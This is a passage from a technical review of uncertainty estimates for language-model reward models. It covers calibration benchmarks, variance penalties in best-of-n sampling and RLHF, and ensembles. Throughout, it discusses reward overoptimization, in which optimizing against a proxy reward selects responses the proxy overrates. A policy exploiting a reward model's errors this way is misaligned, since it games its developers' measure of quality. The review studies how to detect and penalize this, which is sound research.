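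A plausible explanation is that the posteriors were too wide, because confident predictions add almost no curvature. With a strong model and about a thousand easy questions, almost all the variance comes from the prior. Choosing the prior precision by maximizing the evidence would make this worse, since the evidence is highest at a lower precision when the data determine fewer directions. In the table, Laplace-LoRA did best on the largest dataset, which fits this explanation, but Samplawski and colleagues did not test it. They also copied each method's settings from its original code, so tuning the prior precision for the newer models might have helped.

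If the explanation is right, reward models are a more favourable case, because developers train them on tens of thousands of comparisons and raters disagree often enough to keep many probabilities away from 0 and 1.

Laplace-LoRA also did well on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. An 8-billion-parameter vision model answered about half the questions correctly, and Laplace-LoRA reduced its ECE from 43.9 to 6.9, compared with 9.7 for temperature scaling and 17.1 for BLoB. The method seems to work well when a model needs a lot of tempering, and badly when it needs little but has few training examples.

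BLoB, which learns the variances during training, was more dependable. On Winogrande-small, it had an ECE of 10.8 and an NLL of 0.61. An ensemble of ten separately trained LoRA models helped surprisingly little, with an ECE of 19.8 and an NLL of 1.80, probably because its members overfitted the same 640 questions in similar ways.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful with little training data. Their Winogrande results are consistent with this, but every run had 5,000 steps, so the model saw the smallest dataset 125 times and the largest about twice. We therefore can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of repeating them in this experiment.

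They also advise people who mainly want a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. It also worked well under distribution shift, at least on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. That model was trained on OpenBookQA and tested on university-level questions in biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA in all five subjects, for example 19.3 against 28.7 in physics. BLoB was better than temperature scaling in three of the five.

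Another test added noise to medical scans and measured how uncertain each method was about the questions it got wrong. At the highest noise level, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and two other Bayesian methods were much less certain of their wrong answers than the ordinary model. Temperature scaling also did well, even though it applies the same divisor to clean and noisy images. A method can therefore do well on this test without detecting that an input is unusual.

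### Calibration of reward models

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) tested reward models directly, comparing four ways to attach an uncertainty to each score:

- **Ensemble of heads.** Twenty small neural networks score the features of a frozen language model.
- **Ensemble of adapters.** Eight LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head, take the place of the twenty heads.
- **Dropout.** A language model trained directly on comparisons supplies an implicit reward, the log-ratio of a response's probability before and after training. Randomly switching off features in 20 passes gives 20 rewards.
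- **Bayesian linear head.** This is last-layer Laplace with the unweighted curvature matrix.

The comparison did not include Laplace-LoRA. The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, which their developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and dropout were tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. Each method was trained for one pass over one of three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (about 77,000) or Tulu 3 (about 273,000). The methods were then tested on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

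*RewardUQ* converts the uncertainties into upper and lower bounds on each preference probability. Its expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts comparisons into bins by upper bound $\bar p$ and compares the average bound with $P$, the observed frequency of wins:

$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\max\big(P(B_m) - \bar p(B_m),\, 0\big).$$

The lower bounds have the same error as the upper bounds because each comparison is counted in both orders. The measure only penalizes wins that are more frequent than the upper bound, so an interval wide enough that its upper bound is always 1 gets a perfect score.

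Very narrow intervals can also pass an EBCE check. If a model's intervals have zero width, its upper bound equals its predicted probability. Because each comparison appears in both orders, overestimates and underestimates balance, and the EBCE is half the ECE. *RewardUQ* required an EBCE below 1 point when choosing settings, so such a model would qualify if its ECE were below 2 points.

The ranking score is meant to reward informative intervals. It calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With $\mathrm{CT}$ and $\mathrm{CF}$ for the shares of all comparisons that are confident and right, and confident and wrong, and $w$ for accuracy, the score is

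$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w) + \alpha w}.$$

The score depends only on how often the model is confident when it is right and when it is wrong if $\alpha = 0$, and equals $\mathrm{CT} - \mathrm{CF}$ if $\alpha = 1$. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise. Very wide intervals no longer help, because a model that is never confident scores 0.

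Accuracy still has a strong influence at $\alpha = 0.2$, as three invented models show:

| Accuracy | Intervals | CT | CF | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Zero width | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80% | Informative | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 90% | Zero width | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

Good intervals raise the score of the 80% model considerably, but a more accurate model without any uncertainty still beats it.

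In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, the Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback, and the paper does not recommend a single method. The choice of underlying model mattered more than the choice of method. On general-purpose Qwen3, both methods that use frozen features scored lower than the adapter ensemble and dropout. The Skywork models raised accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, so their higher scores partly reflect more accurate rewards.

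Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. As models grew, the share of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

The methods differed little in calibration. ECE was typically below 10 points and EBCE below 4. In the closer examination of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an EBCE below 1 point. One clear exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose EBCE rose sharply.

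These results are encouraging for last-layer Laplace, since a single linear head was competitive with twenty neural networks. But the comparison depends partly on how *RewardUQ* scaled the two methods' standard deviations, using different factors, 0.5 and 2. These factors affect which intervals overlap, and therefore the ranking score.

### Does the variance identify the errors?

Confident predictions can have a lower error rate even when the variance does not identify unreliable rewards. Suppose a model gives every reward an interval of one point either side of its estimate. Half of its comparisons have a reward difference of 1 and half a difference of 3, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Only the pairs with a difference of 3 have intervals that don't overlap, so only those predictions count as confident. The model is wrong on 5% of them and 27% of the others. This gap comes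 entirely from the reward difference, which the model can compute without a posterior. The intervals all have the same width, so they contain no information about which responses are unfamiliar.

A developer can isolate the contribution of the variance by comparing pairs with similar reward differences and checking whether the model is wrong more often when the variance of the difference is high. This test needs only held-out comparisons, so it works for any of the methods in *RewardUQ*.

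Good average calibration is also weak evidence of good calibration on the responses that a search for high rewards selects. In the earlier example of best-of-$n$ sampling, 1 response in 100 was strange, with a reward error of standard deviation 3 instead of 0.5. A model could give every response the average variance, about 0.34, and look well calibrated on ordinary samples. If comparisons involving strange responses made up 2% of the test set, and the model's probabilities for them were off by 40 percentage points, those errors would add at most 0.8 points to the ECE. But at $n = 12{,}500$ nearly every selected response was strange. A benchmark like RewardBench has a similar limitation, because its fixed response pairs do not come from a search against the reward model under test.

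The overall size of the variances strongly affects ECE but matters much less for a penalty. If every variance is ten times too large, dividing the penalty coefficient by ten gives the same ranking of responses, so a badly calibrated posterior can still be useful for a penalty. A well calibrated posterior is useless for this purpose if it gives every response to a prompt the same variance, because no coefficient can then change the ranking.

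Human comparisons record only choices, so to check whether intervals contain the true reward, researchers would have to use a gold model's scores as the true reward. The check should use differences between rewards, since the zero point of each model is arbitrary. If the gold model's labels are drawn with Bradley-Terry probabilities, about 90% of the gold differences should lie within 1.64 posterior standard deviations of the predicted ones. If the response with the higher gold score is always labeled as preferred, the labels do not determine the scale of the rewards, and researchers would first have to rescale one model's scores to match the other's.

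A gold model also allows a direct test of whether responses with higher variance have larger errors. For several responses to one prompt, researchers can subtract each model's average reward from its individual rewards, rescale the results if necessary, and compare the differences between the two models with the posterior variances of the centred rewards.

Even perfect variances would have only a modest association with error size, because a response with a high variance can still have a small error. For two independent Gaussian errors with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first is larger in absolute size with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(s_1/s_2)$. This probability is 89% for standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, but only 62% for variances of 1.00 and 0.45, the values for responses C and A in the earlier example. A weak correlation on ordinary responses would therefore be only weak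 evidence against a posterior. The test should include the highest-scoring of many samples, where errors do the most harm.

Yang and colleagues' question-answering tests, Samplawski and colleagues' work, and *RewardUQ* do not compare the variance of a predicted reward with its error against a gold reward. Best-of-$n$ experiments with a gold model test the relationship between the two indirectly.

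## Penalizing variance in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest place to use the variance of a reward, because only the ranking rule changes:

1. Draw $n$ responses to the prompt from the policy.
2. Compute the reward $r$ and the variance $\Lambda$ of each response.
3. Rank the responses by $r - k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ (a standard-deviation penalty) or by $r - k\Lambda$ (a variance penalty), where the coefficient $k$ sets the strength of the penalty.
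4. Keep the response with the highest penalized score.

Yang and colleagues proposed both penalties for Laplace-LoRA in 2024. The July version of their paper swaps the subscripts "std" and "var" on the two formulas, so the formulas, rather than the subscripts, show which penalty is which.

A developer can find the response with the highest penalized score without computing every variance. The developer can sort the responses by plain reward, compute variances from the top down, and stop when the next plain reward is below the best penalized score so far. The penalty never raises a score, so none of the remaining responses can have a higher penalized score. In the earlier example with one strange response in 100, this search would stop after roughly 20 responses for $n = 12{,}500$ and $k = 1.645$.

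### What the two penalties mean

If the reward's posterior is Gaussian, $r - k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ is one of its lower quantiles. Under that posterior, the probability that the true reward is below the penalized score is 16% when $k = 1$, 5% when $k = 1.645$, and about 3 in 10 million when $k = 5$. A coefficient as large as 5 is hard to justify as a choice of quantile unless the developer thinks the posterior's standard deviations are too small.

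Statisticians call such a quantile a lower confidence bound. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) motivates it with a choice between two options. The first has a true mean of 1 and many observations, and the second has a true mean of 0 and a single observation. If each observation has noise of variance 1, the second option looks better at least 16% of the time, however often the first is observed. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from each average reduces this to about 0.4% when the first option has very many observations. But the same penalty makes errors more likely when the second option is better. If its true mean were 2, it would have the higher average 84% of the time without the penalty and only 26% of the time with it.

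The variance penalty has a different interpretation, based on risk aversion. Let $R$ be the uncertain reward, with mean $r$ and variance $\Lambda$, and suppose a developer values it by the exponential utility $-e^{-\alpha R}$. Under this utility, losing a point of reward hurts more than gaining a point helps. For a Gaussian,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-\alpha R}] = e^{-\alpha r + \alpha^2\Lambda/2}.$$

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed reward that the developer would consider as good as the uncertain one. It is $r - \frac{\alpha}{2}\Lambda$, which is the variance-penalized reward with $k = \alpha/2$.

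Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the same formula from an imaginary adversary. The adversary can replace the posterior over the reward with a worse distribution, but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from the original. If the posterior is Gaussian, the adversary does best by lowering the mean by $\Lambda/\beta$, which incurs a penalty of $\Lambda/(2\beta)$. Adding this penalty to the lowered mean gives $r - \Lambda/(2\beta)$, so $k = 1/(2\beta)$. For simplicity, they set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such coefficient, so the developer still has to choose $k$.

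### Applying them to two responses

In the running example of a reward head with features for detail and humour, response A has a reward of 1.95 and a variance of 0.45, while the funny response B has a reward of 2.14 and a variance of 3.21. Best-of-n sampling selects B when there is no penalty, but switches to A once $k$ exceeds about 0.17 with the standard-deviation penalty, or about 0.07 with the variance penalty.

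The coefficients of the variance and standard-deviation penalties are not on the same scale. If two responses have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, their variances differ by $(s_1 - s_2)(s_1 + s_2)$, so a variance penalty with coefficient $k$ orders the pair exactly as a standard-deviation penalty with coefficient $k(s_1 + s_2)$ would. For A and B, $s_1 + s_2$ is about 2.46, so the variance penalty is stronger at the same $k$. It would be weaker if both standard deviations were below 0.5. Doubling every reward quadruples the variances, so $k$ has to be halved to keep the same variance-penalized ranking.

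Adding a constant to every variance does not change a variance-penalized ranking, because every response's score falls by the same amount. It can change a ranking that penalizes standard deviation. When the shared feature from the earlier example adds 9 to both variances, A still overtakes B at a coefficient of 0.07 under the variance penalty, but the threshold under the standard-deviation penalty rises from 0.17 to 0.46. A developer who uses $k = 0.3$ with the standard-deviation penalty would therefore select B instead of A. This is a good reason to prefer the variance penalty when a developer cannot remove the shared component.

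### Why penalize uncertainty at all?

If the posterior were exactly right, a developer who wanted the highest average reward would ignore the variance. Choosing A over B would give up 0.19 in expected reward. Hahami and colleagues even derive a bonus for uncertainty. They treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is acceptable, average it over the posterior, and obtain $r + \Lambda/(2\beta)$. The correction becomes negative only when they introduce the adversary.

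The practical reason to penalize variance is that the posterior is not exactly right. Under its prior, an unfamiliar feature is equally likely to be good or bad, but unusual text from a language model is probably bad more often than good. A search through thousands of responses also finds the ones the reward model overrates most.

The earlier example with strange responses shows how much a penalty can help when the variances are accurate. If the posterior reports the true error sizes, 0.5 for familiar responses and 3 for strange ones, the standard-deviation penalty has approximately the following effect at $n = 12{,}500$:

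| $k$ | Chance of selecting a strange response | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 1.645 | 10% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.5 |

With $k = 3$, the result is far better than the 1.3 that ten samples gave without a penalty. Extra samples help again because the search now chooses among familiar responses. Limiting $n$ would also avoid the worst outcomes, but would lose most of this gain.

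### How a penalty can reject a better response

Both penalties use the variance of each response's own reward, but the choice depends on differences between rewards, so the penalties can lead to bad decisions among familiar responses. In the running example, response C has more detail than A and no humour. Its reward is 2.92 with a variance of 1.00, and under the posterior, C has a 99.8% chance of being better than A.

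| | Reward | $r-\sqrt\Lambda$ | $r-3\sqrt\Lambda$ | $r-\Lambda$ | $r-3\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.95 | 1.28 | −0.06 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| Response B | 2.14 | 0.35 | −3.23 | −1.07 | −7.48 |
| Response C | 2.92 | 1.92 | −0.09 | 1.91 | −0.09 |

C wins at $k = 1$ and loses to A at $k = 3$ under both penalties. C's variance is higher only because it has more of a feature whose weight is slightly uncertain. Under the standard-deviation penalty, the penalized score of a response without humour is proportional to its detail, with a slope of $0.97 - 0.33k$. When $k$ exceeds about 2.9, the slope is negative and the least detailed of these responses wins.

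Subtracting the candidates' average features before computing the variances largely fixes this. With candidates A, B and C, A overtakes B at a $k$ of 0.37 under the standard-deviation penalty, but overtakes C only at about 50. Under the variance penalty, the values are 0.22 and about 44. The penalty can therefore reject the funny response without rejecting the detailed one. With Laplace-LoRA, the same correction would subtract the average gradient of the candidates' rewards, a step that Yang and colleagues' formulas omit.

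### The 2024 experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the penalties in a small version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model design and presented the results at a 2024 ICML workshop. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model trained on human preferences, taken from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on about 10,000 instruction-following examples. For each training prompt, the policy generated two responses and the gold model labeled the better one. The team trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia proxy on these labels with rank-8 LoRA adapters, then fitted the Laplace posterior.

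For the test, the policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. The team used this one pool to estimate the result for every smaller $n$ as well. They sorted the $N = 12{,}500$ responses to a prompt by the score under test and computed

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gold reward of the response in position $i$, counting from the lowest score. The fraction is the probability that this response wins in a random subset of size $n$, since the other $n-1$ members must come from the $i-1$ responses below it. With $N = 4$ and $n = 2$, for example, the probabilities from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

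This estimator is unbiased, but it relies on fewer responses as $n$ approaches $N$. At $n = 12{,}500$ it uses only the top response to each prompt. If gold rewards vary with a standard deviation of about 1, the average over 1,000 prompts then has a standard error of about 0.03. Differences between methods are probably less noisy, because every method ranked the same responses.

The gold reward of responses chosen with the plain proxy began to fall at high KL divergence, while their proxy reward kept rising. Penalizing uncertainty reduced this fall. The team tried coefficients of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and found the two penalties similar overall, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty, especially at lower KL divergence. They published the results as curves without a table, and didn't state in the text how far the best penalized result exceeded the plain proxy's peak.

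The first version of the paper, from February 2024, also covers coefficients $k$ of 15, 20 and 30. Yang and colleagues found that these larger values hurt the standard-deviation penalty more than the variance penalty. Part of that difference may come from the scale of the rewards, because they used the same values of $k$ for both penalties, and the variance penalty is gentler at a given $k$ when standard deviations are below 0.5. Comparing each penalty at its own best $k$ would be fairer, ideally with $k$ chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another.

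They also observed that the penalty grew with KL divergence, and considered this a promising sign that the posterior was detecting unfamiliar responses. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the variance of a linear reward grows with the square of the features. Responses with extreme scores therefore tend to have high variances even when the comparisons cover their features well, as with response C. A stronger check would be to compare responses with similar proxy rewards and see whether those with higher variances had lower gold rewards.

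The shift from the training data was also fairly mild. The proxy learned from the policy's own responses, and every candidate in the test came from the same policy. Best-of-$n$ sampling picked rare responses, but the policy could produce them without further training. The experiment therefore supports using the penalty for rare responses from a policy the proxy has learned from, and provides less evidence about responses from another model.

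### Combining the posterior with an ensemble

Yang and colleagues also fitted a Laplace posterior around each member of an ensemble. Suppose there are $m$ members, with rewards $r_i$ and variances $\Lambda_i$. The combined reward is the average $\bar{r}$, and the penalized versions are

$$\bar{r} - \frac{k}{m}\sqrt{\sum_i\Lambda_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{r} - \frac{k}{m^2}\sum_i\Lambda_i.$$

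These formulas treat the members as independent measurements of the same reward, so averaging them divides the typical variance by $m$. But the members are trained on the same comparisons, and much of their uncertainty comes from what those comparisons leave out. For example, the linear reward head's loss has one minimum, so five heads trained on the same features and comparisons would have identical weights and posteriors. The formula would still reduce B's variance from 3.21 to 0.64 with five heads, and to 0.03 with 100, without any new comparisons involving humour.

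The formulas also ignore disagreement between the members. Treating the ensemble as a mixture, in which each member's posterior is equally likely to be right, gives the variance

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\Lambda_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i(r_i-\bar{r})^2.$$

Suppose five members score a response at 0.8, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.2, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the five scores is 0.64, so the mixture has a variance of 1.64. The independence formula gives 0.2, as it would if all five scores were 2.0.

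A developer can compensate for the division by $m$ by increasing $k$. Leaving out the disagreement between members is a more serious problem, because increasing $k$ doesn't correct it. If all five members score one response at 2.0, and their scores for a second average 2.1 but vary as widely as those above, the formula penalizes both equally. It therefore selects the second response at every $k$. Using the mixture variance would select the first once $k$ exceeds about 0.16.

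Other methods use disagreement directly. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses an ensemble whose members each output a distribution over scores. It measures uncertainty as either the largest difference between two members' scores or the largest variance among the members' distributions. In the five-member example, the largest difference is 2.4.

Hahami and colleagues point out that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%. A variance penalty can also be too harsh when groups of members give very different scores. If eight members score a response at 3 and two score it at 0, the mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44. At $k = 2$ the penalized score is −0.48, lower than any member's score. The exact exponential-utility calculation, without the Gaussian assumption, gives 0.40.

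In the experiment, the plain ensemble clearly outperformed the single plain model, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. The figures compare the single Laplace model with the single plain model, and the Laplace ensemble with the plain ensemble. They do not compare the single Laplace model with the plain ensemble, the comparison that matters most to a developer who wants to avoid training several models. The paper also does not state how many models the ensemble contained. The results therefore support using the two methods together, but do not establish that one Laplace model can replace an ensemble.

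### Evidence from larger models

A brief search found no replication of the Laplace-LoRA penalty on larger models. Hong and colleagues cite the 2024 result only as earlier work. *RewardUQ* leaves out downstream optimization because the details of training a policy could obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Best-of-$n$ sampling requires no policy training, so it would avoid most of that problem.

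Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) test a related penalty in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They rank responses by a lower confidence bound on a linear reward. Their model estimates how reliably different raters choose the better response, so labels from erratic raters have less influence. They prove that the expected gap between their choice and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also report improvements over ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling in various settings. The proof assumes the true reward is linear in known features, so it does not cover flaws that the features fail to represent.

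Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a larger policy, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 samples per question. Their penalty does not come from a posterior. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy, and used its squared prediction error as the uncertainty. The error should be large for responses unlike those the network was trained on. The training questions all came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512:

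| Test | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty raised peak accuracy on all three tests and reduced the later decline, so it did more than reproduce the effect of drawing fewer samples. But on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward worked best. The reward model may have been inaccurate on these questions. Correct solutions may also tend to resemble the policy's usual output, in which case the penalty would help by favouring typical answers, much as a majority vote does. That benefit might not extend to open-ended requests, where a typical answer is not necessarily a good one.

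Yu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. They scaled the reward and the uncertainty to the same spread and mixed them with a weight between 0 (reward only) and 1 (penalty only). Accuracy at 512 samples rose from 71.2% at a weight of 0 to 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. As a control, they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, which lowered the best accuracy at 512 samples to 74.9%. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the reward model's features to measure unfamiliarity.

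## Penalizing variance in reinforcement learning

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the penalty acts once, on a finished pool of responses. In reinforcement learning, it acts at every training step, and each step changes which responses the policy produces next. One step goes as follows:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model computes a reward $r$ and a variance $\Lambda$ for each response.
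3. The training code replaces $r$ with $r - k\sqrt\Lambda$ or $r - k\Lambda$.
4. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, converts the results into advantages and updates the policy.

PPO applies the KL penalty token by token and adds the penalized reward at the last token. It treats that reward as a constant, so it doesn't need to differentiate $\Lambda$ through the policy. The reward model and its posterior stay fixed during PPO training.

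With the variance penalty, training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r - k\Lambda] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-k\Lambda(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In the running example, responses A and B have rewards of 1.95 and 2.14 and variances of 0.45 and 3.21. If the starting policy produces them equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal policy without a variance penalty produces B about 1.5 times as often as A. With the penalty set to $k = 0.5$, it produces A about 11 times as often as B.

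A response can be rare under the starting policy and still resemble many training responses, in which case the KL penalty discourages it but the variance penalty does not.

### Setting the coefficient

Hahami and colleagues derive the penalized reward $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the expectation is over the posterior and $\beta$ is a coefficient already used in reinforcement learning. If the reward is Gaussian under the posterior, this equals the mean minus $k$ times the variance, with $k = 1/(2\beta)$, so $k$ needs no separate tuning. For an ensemble, the penalized reward approaches the mean score when $\beta$ is large and the lowest member's score when $\beta$ is small.

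A Gaussian puts no lower bound on the score, so under a Laplace posterior the penalty grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.5$ the rule gives $k = 1$, and the ideal policy favours A over B by about 170 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives $k = 5$, the odds are about $10^{59}$ to 1, and the imaginary adversary behind the rule lowers B's mean reward by 18 standard deviations. A Laplace approximation describes the posterior near its peak and is unreliable that far out.

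Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is essential under their rule, and that a freely tuned coefficient may work partly by compensating for miscalibration. They also note that $\beta$ plays two roles, which a developer may prefer to separate. Their argument is theoretical, so a developer should still try several values of $k$.

To improve calibration, they suggest training on soft labels, such as an AI judge's stated confidence, with a proper scoring rule like the Brier score (the squared error of a probability). The ordinary logarithmic loss may suit a Laplace posterior better, because it also accepts soft labels and its curvature is still $p(1-p)$ per comparison, which is never negative. The curvature of the Brier score can be negative, so inverting it might not give a valid covariance.

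### Variance that belongs to the prompt

Features that all responses to a prompt share can add the same amount to each response's variance. Whether this matters depends on how the algorithm computes advantages.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Under the variance penalty, an extra $c(x)$ in every response's variance lowers each reward and the average by the same $k\,c(x)$, so it cancels. As in best-of-$n$ sampling, it doesn't cancel under the standard-deviation penalty.

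Original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify a tiny penalty. If two responses have the same reward but variances of 1.0 and 1.1, their penalized rewards differ by 0.01 when $k = 0.1$. After the division, their advantages are 1 and −1, as they would be for any positive $k$. Dr.GRPO, a variant that Ono and colleagues use, omits the division.

Methods that compare responses across prompts do not remove the variance that a prompt adds. Suppose a batch contains one response to each of two prompts, both with A's features, and the second prompt adds 9 to the variance. At $k = 0.5$, the penalized rewards are 1.73 and −2.77. Subtracting the batch average gives advantages of 2.25 and −2.25, although nothing suggests that one response is better.

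Over many samples these pushes average out, because the policy cannot make every response to a prompt less likely. The extra amount therefore adds noise to training rather than a steady bias. PPO's value network, which predicts expected reward, removes the extra amount once it has learned to predict it. The damage lasts longer if a developer fine-tunes on the highest-scoring responses in a batch that mixes prompts, since the filter would discard every response to some prompts.

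Subtracting the group average removes only an additive constant. Suppose a prompt asks for a joke, so that every response has 3 extra units of humour. In the running example, humour has an estimated weight of zero, so the rewards don't change, but A's variance becomes 6.45 and B's 17.21. The gap grows from 2.76 to 10.76, which increases the penalty on choosing B, even though the uncertainty about which response is better hasn't changed.

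Subtracting the group's average features before computing the variances would remove this effect, as it does in best-of-$n$ sampling. But in reinforcement learning, the group changes with the policy. In a group of seven copies of A and one of B, the centred variances are 0.04 for A and 2.04 for B, so the penalty discourages B. If training still shifts the group to seven copies of B and one of A, the variances swap and the penalty discourages A. In a group of one A and one B, the variances are equal and the penalty has no effect.

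A developer can avoid this by subtracting the average features of the starting policy's responses, which don't change during training. If those responses resemble A, then A's variance is 0 and B's is 2.67, whatever the current policy produces.

### A fixed posterior and a moving policy

Laplace-LoRA's linearized variance formula is accurate only if the reward is nearly linear in the weights over their plausible range. This may not hold for responses far from the training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such responses.

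The formula can give a variance of zero even when the reward is uncertain. Suppose the reward of an unusual response is $\max(0, \theta)$, where the weight $\theta$ has a posterior mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The gradient at −0.1 is zero, so the linearized variance is zero. But $\theta$ is positive with probability 46%, and the true standard deviation of the reward is 0.55.

Such errors are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$n$ sampling, because a policy that samples responses with high rewards and wrongly small variances will produce more of them at the next step. Training can therefore over-optimize the penalized reward, as it can any other proxy.

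As an illustration, the formula suggests a way to check the variance. Under the linear approximation, moving the weights by $\Sigma J^\top/\sqrt\Lambda$ raises the reward by exactly one standard deviation, $\sqrt\Lambda$. A developer can make that change, score the response again and see whether the reward rises by that much. If it doesn't, the variance is unreliable for that response. A posterior on a linear head always passes this check, even when the problem doesn't show up in the features. To address the shift itself, a developer can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model and posterior.

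### The missing runs

In the July 2024 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of Laplace-LoRA "also holds in RLHF", where they say it achieved the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. However, their results section covers only best-of-$n$ experiments. In the appendix on experimental details, they say they will give settings for RLHF, but they give them only for supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. The paper includes one response from a badly overoptimized policy, but no learning curve or table for a policy trained with the variance penalty.

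A search found no later or longer version of the paper that includes these runs. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Yang, Adam X* lists the paper under ICLR and ICML workshops in 2024. The runs may well exist, but without the coefficient, the number of seeds or the gold rewards, a developer can't rely on the claim.

### A confidence region on the last layer

The nearest published test of such a penalty comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They measure the uncertainty of a reward from the features $z$ that enter the linear head:

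$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i\big(z_{w,i}z_{w,i}^\top + z_{l,i}z_{l,i}^\top\big),$$

where $z_{w,i}$ and $z_{l,i}$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $i$. They derive $U$ as the width of a confidence interval, up to an added constant that they drop. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network.

The formula has the same form as the Laplace standard deviation, $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, but $M$ sums over single responses, while $H$ sums over differences between paired responses. With $u_i = z_{w,i} - z_{l,i}$ and $s_i = z_{w,i} + z_{l,i}$, each comparison adds $\frac12 u_iu_i^\top + \frac12 s_is_i^\top$ to $M$ and $p_i(1-p_i)u_iu_i^\top$ to $H$, where $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most 1/4. With the same $\lambda$, $M$ is therefore at least as large as $H$ in every direction, so the uncertainty computed from $M$, before scaling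 by $b$, is never larger than the Laplace value.

The constant $b$ can correct the overall size, but not the terms in $s_i$, which lower the variance along a direction simply because training responses contained it. For example, if a reward head's only feature is politeness and all 84 responses in 42 comparisons have a politeness of 1, the comparisons provide no evidence about whether raters like politeness. With $\lambda = 1$, a new response with a politeness of 5 has a Laplace variance of 25, compared with $25/85 \approx 0.29$ from $M$. A policy penalized using $M$ could therefore exaggerate a trait that all the training responses share and incur little penalty. However, $M$ also gives low variance to prompt features that are common in the training data, so it has less of the prompt-level variance described above.

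Zhang and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty $U$ tracks errors during PPO. They used a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gold model with a 7-billion-parameter proxy and policy, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize. Every ten steps they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and $U$. $U$ rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on TL;DR, and using five models did not fix this.

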